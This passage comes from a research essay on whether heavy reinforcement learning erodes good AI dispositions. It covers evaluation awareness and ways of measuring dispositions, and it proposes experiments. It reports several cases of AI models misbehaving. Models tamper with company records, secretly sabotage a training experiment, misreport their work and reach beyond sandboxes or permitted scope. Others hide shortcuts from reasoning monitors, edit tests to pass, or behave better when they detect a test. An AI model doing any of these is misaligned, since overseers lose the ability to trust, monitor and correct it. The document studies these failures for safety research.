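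Reinforcement learning probably accounts for only part of that fall. Yang and colleagues also give 69.6% as the largest drop that the trigger produces in the trained models, which includes the trigger's own effect. In their steering experiments, the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models scored only 36 and 28 out of 100 for query safety before any steering. Instruction tuning had apparently given these models little protection once they were pushed into searching, so the later training had less protection to remove than the headline figures imply.

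Even so, the trained models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones under the same trigger, in both model families, at all four sizes, and with both training algorithms and both kinds of search. Over the 200 steps, the trained models' queries under the trigger gradually became less safe, while the models answered more questions correctly. Yang and colleagues think the reward favoured queries that closely repeat the question, because these find the answer more often. This is harmless for ordinary questions, but repeating a harmful request means searching for harmful material.

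The change was also visible inside the models. In each instruction-tuned model, a direction in the model's activity separates harmful searches from harmless ones. By step 200, the trained model's activity lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of that direction. The direction existed before the run, which suggests that reinforcement learning shifted the model along an existing tendency rather than creating a new one.

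The remedy uses the same direction. At each search, a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model measures how far the query leans towards the harmful side, and the training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d),

where h is the model's internal state at the start of the query, d is the harmful direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This brought search safety back to the level of the instruction-tuned models with little loss of accuracy, although the training questions were all harmless. About 10% of Qwen's ordinary queries and 14% of Llama's leaned far enough to receive a penalty, which was apparently enough. A penalty on a random direction did nothing. But Yang and colleagues tested the remedy with the same trigger they had used to find the problem, so a different trigger might still succeed, and "restored" means restored to a starting level that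 was already low.

This is the clearest case here of a model's conduct getting worse under a reward that doesn't measure that conduct. The lost conduct came from instruction tuning, not pretraining. Each set-up was run only once, the models were small, and search was the only tool tested. Still, only 200 steps of training on trivia questions produced a decline that ordinary refusal tests did not detect at all, so a retention ratio based on those tests would have been close to 1.

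### Weaker responses to an assigned persona

Early training text is supposed to affect a model's conduct through the character the model adopts, so it matters whether rewarding correct answers changes how strongly the model expresses any character. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PerMix-RLVR* with personas assigned by a prompt, such as a carpenter or a kindergartener. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics in different ways, then used PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, to measure how well each copy stayed in character.

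| Training | Persona consistency |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 3.19 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 3.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning with random personas in the prompts | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning weakened the personas slightly, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems weakened them about five times as much. A drop of 0.13 might be little more than noise. Oh and colleagues also compared released models. A judge model rated Llama's 8-billion-parameter model more convincing as a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B, which had gone through RLVR, in 50% of pairs, and rated Qwen3-32B more convincing in 33%. These models differ in size, family and nearly everything else, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

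Their explanation is that a reward for right answers filters styles by how often they succeed. Let π₀(s) be the probability that the starting model uses style s on a problem, and μ(s) the probability that it answers correctly in that style. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy uses the style with a probability proportional to

π₀(s) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)].

If a formal style is right 80% of the time and a childish one 20%, the odds move towards the formal style by at most a factor of four, the ratio of the two success rates, however small β becomes. A style disappears only if it never succeeds. The selection between styles is weaker than the log-odds model implies because here the language model can also learn to answer correctly within each style.

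The remedy that follows from this account is to attach a random persona to each training problem, so that the model learns to answer correctly in many characters instead of dropping those that rarely come up. This raised persona consistency above its starting level and made accuracy less dependent on the persona. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the worst persona scored 41.0%, compared with 34.0% after ordinary RLVR, while average accuracy hardly changed.

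A model that responds less to assigned personas might have a weaker character in general, or its default Assistant character might be harder to change. A weaker character would make early text matter less, because the model would act more like a problem-solver and less like anyone in particular. If the default is harder to change, an early disposition that had already become part of it would be more likely to persist. Oh and colleagues measured role-play, not values, so their results don't favour either possibility.

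### Why released models can't settle the question

Frontier models go through far more training than the models in these experiments, but it is hard to tell from their conduct what reinforcement learning alone changed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct. OpenAI credits changes at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

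Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. According to the Wall Street Journal's article, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on a task early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and pursuing a task when it becomes difficult.

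The rise in both effort and overreach would fit the view that heavy reinforcement learning erodes good character, since rewarding a model for finishing hard tasks could well teach it to ignore limits that get in the way. But other explanations fit equally well. The pretraining data might have changed again, the safety training might have been weaker, or the model might have become capable enough to do things its predecessor couldn't attempt. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause when it cancelled the release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

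Improvements are just as hard to attribute. Separating the effects of pretraining data and reinforcement learning on GPT-6 Astra would require one model with the old data and new reinforcement learning, and another with the new data and old reinforcement learning. The public has only the model with the old versions of both and the model with the new versions of both. If the flags fell by half, either change could have caused the entire drop, both could have contributed, or one could have increased the flags while the other reduced them by more.

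Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested released models from six developers as agents in simulated work. When a user wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in 20 of 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did.

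These large differences in conduct could come from pretraining text, safety training, reinforcement learning or the scenarios themselves. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. A model that didn't misbehave in any of its 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to 16%.

Released models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, and OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Improved test results could therefore come partly from models getting better at recognizing tests.

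Developers can see more than outsiders because they have copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. Testing these copies would show how much the model's conduct changed during the run, but not how the model would have turned out with different pretraining text. That would require a control model, which at frontier scale means paying for much of the training twice. OpenAI evidently doesn't take the outcome of a large run for granted. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's largest planned run was on hold while it used smaller ones to assess behaviour and gather evidence of alignment.

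## Measuring dispositions rather than outputs

A retention ratio compares scores, but a pretraining intervention is meant to give a model a good disposition. Scores come from situations that researchers chose, so they don't directly measure how the model would act in situations nobody has tried, including some that arise only once millions of people use it. Long reinforcement learning could change a model's test answers, its ability to recognise tests and its conduct elsewhere by quite different amounts.

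### What a disposition is

The simplest definition of a disposition is a conditional. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it, and a model is honest if it would tell the truth when lying would benefit it. Philosophers have long known that this definition fails in some cases, and those cases resemble problems in testing language models.

In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and cuts the current. The wire is live, but touching it never produces a shock. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish because it vanishes when someone tests it. Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) describes masking, as when a glass is fragile but packing inside it stops it from breaking. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a mimic of fragility.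 A man hates the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and whenever he hears it, he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish ends up in pieces after being struck, but it was never fragile.

A model that behaves well only under test is usually most like a glass packed in padding, which is still fragile even though the padding keeps it from breaking. The model's parameters don't change during the test. If it would tamper with records in ordinary work but holds back when it notices signs of an evaluation, it still has the tendency to tamper, and recognizing the evaluation masks that tendency.

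The same model looks more like Martin's wire if we attribute the disposition to the character it is playing rather than to its parameters. According to the persona selection model, everything in the prompt is evidence about who the Assistant is, so signs of a test might bring out a more careful character. The character that would have tampered would then be absent during the test.

A developer can also respond to a failed test by changing the model's parameters, training it on similar scenarios until it passes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

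In each case, something other than a good disposition produces the model's good test results, as in the example of the man who tears up the dish.

Lewis's remedy was to say that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would produce the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead proposed that a thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the ways it could be struck, which differ in force, angle and surface. For language models, Lewis's account suggests looking inside the network, while Manley and Wasserman's suggests testing under many conditions.

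Minder and colleagues define a persona in a way that fits the second approach. They treat it as a constant pattern in how a speaker's conduct depends on the situation, so the persona and the situation together predict the conduct. The same persona can therefore behave differently in different situations, just as a person can write formally at work and casually to friends.

This allows a fairly exact definition. Let p(c) be the probability that a model acts well in condition c. Its disposition is the whole function p, over tested and untested conditions alike. Any single number is a weighted average,

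D = Σ w(c) · p(c),

where the weights w(c) add up to one and express how much each condition matters. Suppose model A acts well in 95% of chats and 60% of agentic tasks, while model B manages 85% in both. If chats have 90% of the weight, A scores 91.5% and B scores 85%. If the weights are equal, A scores 77.5% and B is ahead. A test estimates D only if its conditions resemble the ones that matter, in roughly the right proportions.

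### What the usual tests measure

Most persistence experiments use multiple-choice questions. Researchers often infer the model's preference from the probabilities it gives to the options instead of letting it write an answer. Minder and colleagues did this because models may refuse to choose. They also shuffled the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first, and removed questions that an audit found to be mislabelled.

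With two options, A and B, the score is typically

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

A model that gives A a probability of 6% and B a probability of 2% therefore scores 75% for A, although it would write something else 92% of the time. The score can also change because the model gets better or worse at answering in the required format, as happened when chemistry training lowered the probability of the answer letters in Minder and colleagues' models. A model may also score highly because the content is familiar. Tice and colleagues' questions describe the same kinds of dilemma as their documents, so a model may recognise which option belongs in such a text without being inclined to act on it.

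The pattern of answers across many questions can be more informative than a single total. Minder and colleagues used dilemmas such as one in which an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them counts towards truthfulness, and hiding them to keep the drug available counts towards care. They combined such choices into ratings for 16 values, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. The models trained on value-laden comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. A habit of picking the first option would not produce that pattern, but a model could still learn which values a good assistant is supposed to prefer and answer accordingly.

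Free answers in conversation avoid the problem of format, but they need a grader, usually another model, whose standards may be poor. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score replies in preference training. This worked worse than just checking that the assistant had not taken the harmful action. They think the scoring model was poor at recognizing good conduct in agentic dilemmas.

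A good answer in conversation may be recited from memory. Kutasov and colleagues worried that their models would memorise Claude's constitution without adopting its values. Across models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of its content. This evidence is weakened by differences in how many documents the models were trained on, since training on more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on the open questions, and they can't fully explain why. A retention ratio for knowledge of the constitution could therefore differ considerably from one for its values.

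Staged tasks with tools come closest to the behavior of interest. In Anthropic's Siren test, a model does routine work inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to limit what the model can reach), with something useful left outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to gain access to something there, in 21–32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

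So the same models look careless or obedient depending on a few sentences in the prompt. They seem to have a fairly strong tendency to obey stated limits and a weaker one to infer unstated limits. Anthropic had also added training against this kind of rule-breaking to its supervised data and to some reinforcement-learning environments. One of the test's developers thinks this could be a main reason the newest models did better. Their disposition may really have improved, or they may have improved mostly in situations that resemble Siren.

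### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The same article mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after the company told them they were being monitored.

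A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is, or believe it without acting on that belief. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema separates awareness from invariance, which is how far a model acts the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic has reviewed transcripts of automated audits with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge model found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this changed the models' conduct, or whether it made their conduct better or worse.

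A little algebra shows why both pieces of information matter. Let a be the probability that a model believes it is in a test when it is in one, and b the probability that it believes this during real use. Let g be its rate of good conduct when it believes it is in a test, and h its rate otherwise. The difference between its test score and its real conduct is then

(a − b) · (g − h).

In the invented examples below, every model believes it is in a test in 90% of tests.

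| Type of model | b | g | h | Good conduct in tests | Good conduct in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises tests and behaves better in them | 10% | 99% | 80% | 97% | 82% |
| Suspects a test nearly everywhere | 80% | 99% | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| Acts the same either way | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Treats tests as games | 10% | 70% | 95% | 73% | 93% |

The first two models get the same test score but differ by 13 points in real use, because the second can't distinguish testing from real use. A test score such as 96% is therefore hard to interpret without the matching score from real use. The third model behaves the same in both settings, so its ability to distinguish them does no harm.

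Something similar to the case in the last row could have contributed to real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that believes such a prompt has less reason to hold back, so its conduct in this kind of test could look worse than it would be elsewhere, although the damage in these incidents was real.

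Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI investigated and found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. When nothing in the task suggests a test, the improvement should remain if it came from training but shrink if it came from awareness.

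More realistic tests help separate these explanations, but not completely. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. The company accepts that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

A model's stated reasons don't always reveal its dispositions either. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes reasoning in which Argon rejects a dishonest trick because otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Rejecting the trick was right, but it is unclear whether Argon would have done so if it had not expected anyone to write about it.

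Test awareness could distort the results of persistence experiments in either direction. If reinforcement learning makes both models better at recognising tests, their scores may converge even though their behaviour in real use differs as much as before. If documents about AI safety dilemmas make only the treated model better at recognising tests, it may keep a lead in test scores that disappears in real use.

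### When outputs and tendencies come apart

A measure of a model's behaviour can improve while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of 100 tasks and admits 30 of those shortcuts in its written reasoning. The developer then penalises every admission. After more training, the model still takes 40 shortcuts but admits only 10. Admitted shortcuts have fallen by two thirds, but unmentioned ones have risen from 10 to 30.

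A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving the task properly. If the model still took shortcuts but stopped mentioning them, a researcher who counted only the admissions would wrongly conclude that it had become much more honest.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models describe Claude's views differently from their own. The difference remained when the fine-tuning data included high-quality replies in line with the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. A persistence experiment could therefore give a different result depending on whether its questions were about Claude's views or the model's own. Neither kind of question measures conduct directly, and questions about Claude may test only what the model learned about Claude from text.

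The gap also appears in actions. In the cancer-research scenario, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names, although its rate of sabotage under its own name was also quite high. The worse behaviour is partly excusable, since a prompt about an AI with another name may read like a request to continue a story about somebody else. But companies that build products on a model often rename the assistant. If good conduct depends on the name, a test that always uses "Claude" measures the model's behaviour only under the name where it behaves best.

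### Whether there is a single disposition to measure

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI models that did well on one alignment test had only a weak tendency to do well on others. They compared models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large collection of tests on subjects such as reward hacking, scheming, factual accuracy and flattery. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, while chance would usually have given a value between −0.019 and 0.029. The tendency should be stronger if every test imperfectly measures one underlying quality, as researchers often imply when they speak of how aligned a model is.

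Suppose that a single disposition caused all of this correlation and affected every test equally. Each test would then correlate with the disposition at √0.107, or about 0.33, and the disposition would explain about 11% of the variation in its scores. One test would be a very poor measure of it. The average of k tests would do better, with a correlation of

√( 0.107k / (1 + 0.107(k − 1)) ),

which is 0.74 for ten tests and 0.93 for fifty. A low average correlation therefore doesn't rule out a common disposition, but it does rule out measuring one with a single test.

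Jagadeesh and colleagues scored models on their own test of good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. That score correlated with factual accuracy at 0.85 and with a test of deception at 0.84, but its average correlation with all the alignment tests was 0.25. It seems that some of the tests are related and others have little to do with them.

The single combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, known as the first principal component, explained 28.2% of the variation. That is more than the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance if the tests were unrelated, but it leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

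Even the shared part may not be a disposition. The scores for good traits rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5.5, and newer models are also more capable. Any two tests on which newer models do better will correlate, even if the improvements have separate causes. The models also come from one company, which may have worked on several problems at once.

A low correlation could also be misleading, since tests can correlate across models only if the models differ. If every model were equally honest, the differences between their scores on honesty tests would be only noise, even though the disposition would be real in all of them. Saturated tests can also correlate poorly, because nearly every model scores close to the maximum.

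An experiment is better evidence than these correlations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits only in conversations about health, conduct also improved on most tests of other subjects. That is hard to explain if every test measured a separate habit. Models most likely have several partly connected tendencies, some broader than others. If so, a persistence study should report a retention ratio for each group of related tests, because an average could hide the loss of one tendency when another survives.

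### Varying the distance from training

A researcher can test for a broad tendency by ordering tests by how far they are from the intervention's text. For example, the tests could start with questions that the documents cover, then move to new questions in the same style, ordinary conversations, and long tasks with tools. The researcher should set this order before seeing the results, so that nobody can call a test distant because the model failed it. Measuring the treated–control difference at each distance, before and after reinforcement learning, would then show whether the effect was narrow from the start or narrowed during training.

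OpenAI's midtraining experiment had a clear effect on the questions closest to the training data and none on agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues' work shows why tests further from the training data are necessary. Training on staged dilemmas much like the test lowered the measured rate of harmful actions but didn't improve conduct on a separate automated audit. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Training on conversations about users' ethical dilemmas, which are much less like the test, improved results on both the test and the audit.

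The main weakness is that distance is a matter of judgement. A conversation about medical ethics may have the same subject as the documents, while a coding task may have the same structure, with a temptation followed by a choice. Distant tests are also often harder, so a weak effect there could mean that the model failed to understand the task. Asking the model to describe the right action would help show whether it understood.

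### Changing names, templates and prompts

A researcher could also run the same scenario with five names for the AI, four chat templates (the layouts that mark who is speaking) and six system prompts, including one that states the rules and one that doesn't. If the treated model's lead appears under every combination, it more likely comes from a general tendency. If it appears only under the template used in fine-tuning, it probably depends on the format the model learned.

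To study evaluation awareness, the researcher would remove signs of testing from half of the scenarios and keep everything else the same. The difference in the model's behavior between the halves is a direct estimate of the effect of those signs, but not of any signs that nobody thought to remove.

The number of runs this method needs grows quickly. The example above has 120 combinations, so running each one a hundred times would take 12,000 runs per model. Reporting only the average would also discard much of the information, since a model that acts well in 119 combinations and badly in one has a specific problem that a user may run into every day.

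Consistency isn't always desirable either. A model that plays a villain in a story should write villainous lines, and a changed system prompt may give it legitimate new instructions. Before running the test, the researcher has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the model's behavior. For example, a rule against tampering with records should apply regardless of the assistant's name, but permission to look outside a sandbox can reasonably depend on the prompt.

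### Estimating rare behaviour

Some of the most important differences between models may be in behaviour that happens once in thousands of attempts. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without any cases. Comparing two models takes a similar number of runs. If each model is run 30,000 times, a treated model with a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about three cases, and a control with a rate of one in 2,000 would produce about fifteen.

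Sampling several replies to each prompt makes rare failures easier to detect. For most of their jailbreaks, Minder and colleagues counted a success if any of five replies complied. If each reply has a 2% chance of complying, this rule gives a success rate of about 10%, and if each has a 20% chance, it gives 67%. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a user would encounter a failure.

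Researchers can sometimes use a model's token probabilities to measure a rare behavior instead of counting how often it occurs. If a model is about to type a command and gives the first token of a tampering command a probability of one in 10,000, a researcher can read that number directly without waiting for the model to produce the token. However, this covers only one wording at one moment, and a model can reach the same misconduct by many routes.

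Large developers can also search real records. After finding that Claude had reached outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A useful failure rate would require a count of the transcripts that gave the model an opportunity to do something similar, because most of the 481 million did not.

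Searches can miss cases too. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. AISI tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Nobody had planned to test for one of the cheating attempts it describes, which happened when a misconfigured evaluation was impossible to solve and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system.

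The problem may be getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If reinforcement learning makes misconduct harder to detect, a lower measured rate after training is weak evidence of a lower true rate.

### Measuring how a model learns

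A behaviour that has disappeared from test results may still be easy to bring back. To find out, a researcher can take copies of the treated and control models after reinforcement learning, train both on a small set of examples of the lost behaviour, and count how many examples each needs to reach the same score. If the treated model needs n_T and the control needs n_C, the saving is

1 − n_T / n_C.

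For example, if the treated model recovers after 200 examples and the control needs 1,000, the saving is 80%. The early text then still has an effect, even if the two models had identical scores when the retraining began. In a comparable measurement, Li and colleagues found that midtraining reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 40 to 60, though they used no reinforcement learning.

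Comparing how quickly the two models relearn a lost behaviour would help to distinguish a disposition that later training destroyed from one that it disconnected from the assistant. But a model may also relearn quickly because it knows the vocabulary, or because it learns everything quickly. Training copies of both models on an unrelated behaviour, and on the opposite of the lost one, would show whether the advantage is specific to the lost behaviour. Fast relearning also shouldn't count as persistence in the ordinary sense, because a model that needs 200 more examples to become honest is still not honest when people use it.

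Another approach gives both models identical fine-tuning and compares how they generalise. Fine-tuning examples rarely determine how a model should act in other situations, so its generalisation depends partly on what it was like before. This is why models fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences developed different politics in Li and colleagues' experiment. The method can reveal differences even between models that answered every question the same way before fine-tuning.

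Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, and both learned it to a similar extent. Dividing the fall in the general misalignment score by the fall on HealthBench gives about 1.0 (0.36/0.35) for the model without reinforcement learning and 0.26 (0.08/0.31) for the one rewarded for good traits. This ratio corrects for the possibility that one model learned less from the examples.

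The ratio is only as reliable as the two tests it combines, and it becomes unstable when the intended lesson has little effect. It also depends on the fine-tuning data. A model might resist generalising from bad medical advice but not from insecure code.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measures try to find the basis of a disposition rather than infer it from conduct. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, are a common example. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as dishonesty, and then to show its opposite. They average the model's internal activity over each set of replies and subtract one average from the other,

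v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

The result is a direction, v, in the model's activity. Researchers score a new reply by measuring how far the model's activity points along v. Comparing scores from before and after training shows whether the model has moved towards the trait, possibly before its behaviour changes.

The measurement assumes that v still represents the trait after training. Reinforcement learning might move the trait to a new direction, and a low score along the old one would then be weak evidence that the trait had weakened. A researcher can check for this by extracting the vector again from the trained model. If the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.3, the old vector captures only 9% (0.3²) of the new one's squared length. The researcher can also test whether the old vector still predicts behavior on new tasks and whether adding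 it to the model's activations still produces the trait.

Some evidence suggests that internal measures can remain useful during reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' search experiments, a direction taken from the model before the run still distinguished harmful searches after 200 steps, and a penalty based on it restored much of the lost safety. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that an internal probe could identify models that were about to start hacking while their behaviour still looked good. But a probe for one narrow behaviour in a short run is an easier case than a vector for honesty in a run of many weeks. It is not yet known whether persona vectors still represent the same traits after that much training.

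Researchers can compare two models directly without choosing a trait in advance. They can train a shared dictionary of features, patterns that recur in the internal activity of both models, and search for those that one model uses much more than the other. In a persistence experiment, they could list the features that separate the treated model from the control before reinforcement learning, then check which still do afterwards. Interpreting the features is the difficult part. Marks and colleagues' caution applies here too, since features from pretraining may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would exaggerate how much has persisted. A difference in features may also have no effect on behaviour.

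These methods can still involve a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness shows. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript, and another model then judges on a scale from 1 to 10 whether the internal readings relate to a concrete choice. A score of 6 or higher means the judge saw such a connection, but it doesn't show that the tested model would have chosen differently without the awareness. Suppressing the relevant internal activity and running the scenario again would be a more direct test, provided the suppression doesn't disturb anything else.

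Any of these measures can stop working if developers train against it. Penalizing activity along a persona vector rewards the model for lowering the reading, just as penalizing the shortcuts it admits to rewards it for leaving them out of its reasoning. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage of its safety report quoted by thezvi. A persistence experiment should likewise include at least some tests and internal measures that are not used to train either model or to decide when to stop training.

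## Experiments that would test erosion under heavy reinforcement learning

To show that heavy reinforcement learning erodes an early disposition, researchers need a disposition they can measure before the run, a control model that differs only in its early text, a reward whose direction they know, and a long run. Published experiments have some of these but not all. OpenAI's control model was trained without the documents and got no other text in their place, and Anthropic's reward favoured the conduct its documents taught. Public runs can also be very short. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of whether a gain in coding skill from midtraining survives reinforcement learning, with 20 update steps and one run per model. The gain on a software benchmark rose from 2.0 points to 2.6, which shows only that it wasn't lost in the first 20 steps.

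The experiment proposed here pairs each of four kinds of document with each of three kinds of reward, for 12 conditions, and runs each condition four times. It starts from an open base model with about 32 billion parameters, such as the larger Olmo 3, and adds the documents in midtraining. Every model then goes through the same supervised fine-tuning, which includes some safety examples because without them the assistant may never take on the character that the documents describe.

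Researchers should test the models before starting reinforcement learning. If the documents about good conduct don't improve behaviour by at least 10 points on tests unlike the documents, the improvement is too small to study its erosion, and the documents need more work. The improvement was probably too small on agentic tasks in OpenAI's run.

### Four kinds of document

All four sets contain the same number of tokens. One is ordinary web text unrelated to AI. Baines and colleagues used a control of this kind, matched in tokens to their other midtraining sets. The other three describe AIs in the same situations with the same options. The AI rejects the bad option in the aligned set and takes it in the misaligned set. In the neutral set, the document ends before the AI chooses.

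The neutral set tests the salience hypothesis that any text about AI misconduct helps. Comparing it with the web text estimates the effect of the subject. The main comparison, between the aligned and neutral sets, estimates the effect of the AI's choice. It also controls for knowledge of how to cheat, since all three sets describe the same methods.

A neutral document that leaves its story unfinished may not be entirely neutral, because the model may supply the ending it expects. Mixing good and bad endings in equal parts is an alternative, but Tice and colleagues found that documents about bad conduct can have surprising effects, so results from a mixture would be harder to interpret. A small pilot could compare the two approaches.

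The misaligned set helps separate erosion from the effect of the reward. If reinforcement learning erodes early dispositions of every kind, the aligned and misaligned models should both move towards the neutral ones, from opposite sides. If the reward causes the change, all the models should move in the same direction.

### Three rewards on the same tasks

The reinforcement learning consists of agentic coding tasks, in the same order for every model. In a tenth of them the model can edit the tests that check its work. The three conditions treat such edits differently:

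- With the opposed reward, the program runs the edited tests, so a model can pass by tampering.
- With the indifferent reward, it runs a protected copy of the original tests, so editing them achieves nothing.
- With the favourable reward, it runs the protected copy and gives zero to any attempt that edited the tests.

The effect would be easier to find if every task had a loophole, but few developers would train on such a set. If a tenth of the tasks have one, most of the run is ordinary coding training, whichever reward applies.

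The indifferent reward will not be perfectly indifferent. A model that spends its time editing tests may fail to solve the problem, in which case honest work gets a higher reward. The researchers should therefore compare the average reward of attempts with and without tampering within each task, because models may tamper mostly on the hard ones. If tampering lowers the reward by 0.1 points on average in the "indifferent" condition, the analysis should use that difference instead of assuming it is zero.

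*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for changing one detail of the reward and nothing else. It trained 32-billion-parameter models from the same starting point on the same programming problems, but varied the size of the test inputs. Small inputs let slow programs pass. On hard problems, models trained with a loose version of the reward exceeded the time or memory limit 17.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the strictest version, although the models solved about the same share of problems.

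Zheng and colleagues also averaged the weights of models trained with loose and strict rewards, and the averaged models behaved much like models trained with intermediate rewards. If averaging also works for tampering, researchers could estimate the effect of intermediate rewards without more training runs.

Every condition has to use the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes runs on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.02. With the penalty, the model's written reasoning was unfaithful more often, and the researchers suspect this is why general misalignment was also lower. Setting the penalty to zero would match several of the large published runs.

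### How far to run

Each run lasts 8,000 updates, and the researchers test the model before the run and after 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 updates. Doubling the number of updates from one test to the next covers a wide range of doses with few tests, which suits a question about the effect of much larger doses. The researchers should save more checkpoints than they test so that if conduct changes sharply between 1,000 and 2,000 updates, for example, they can test the checkpoints in between to find out when.

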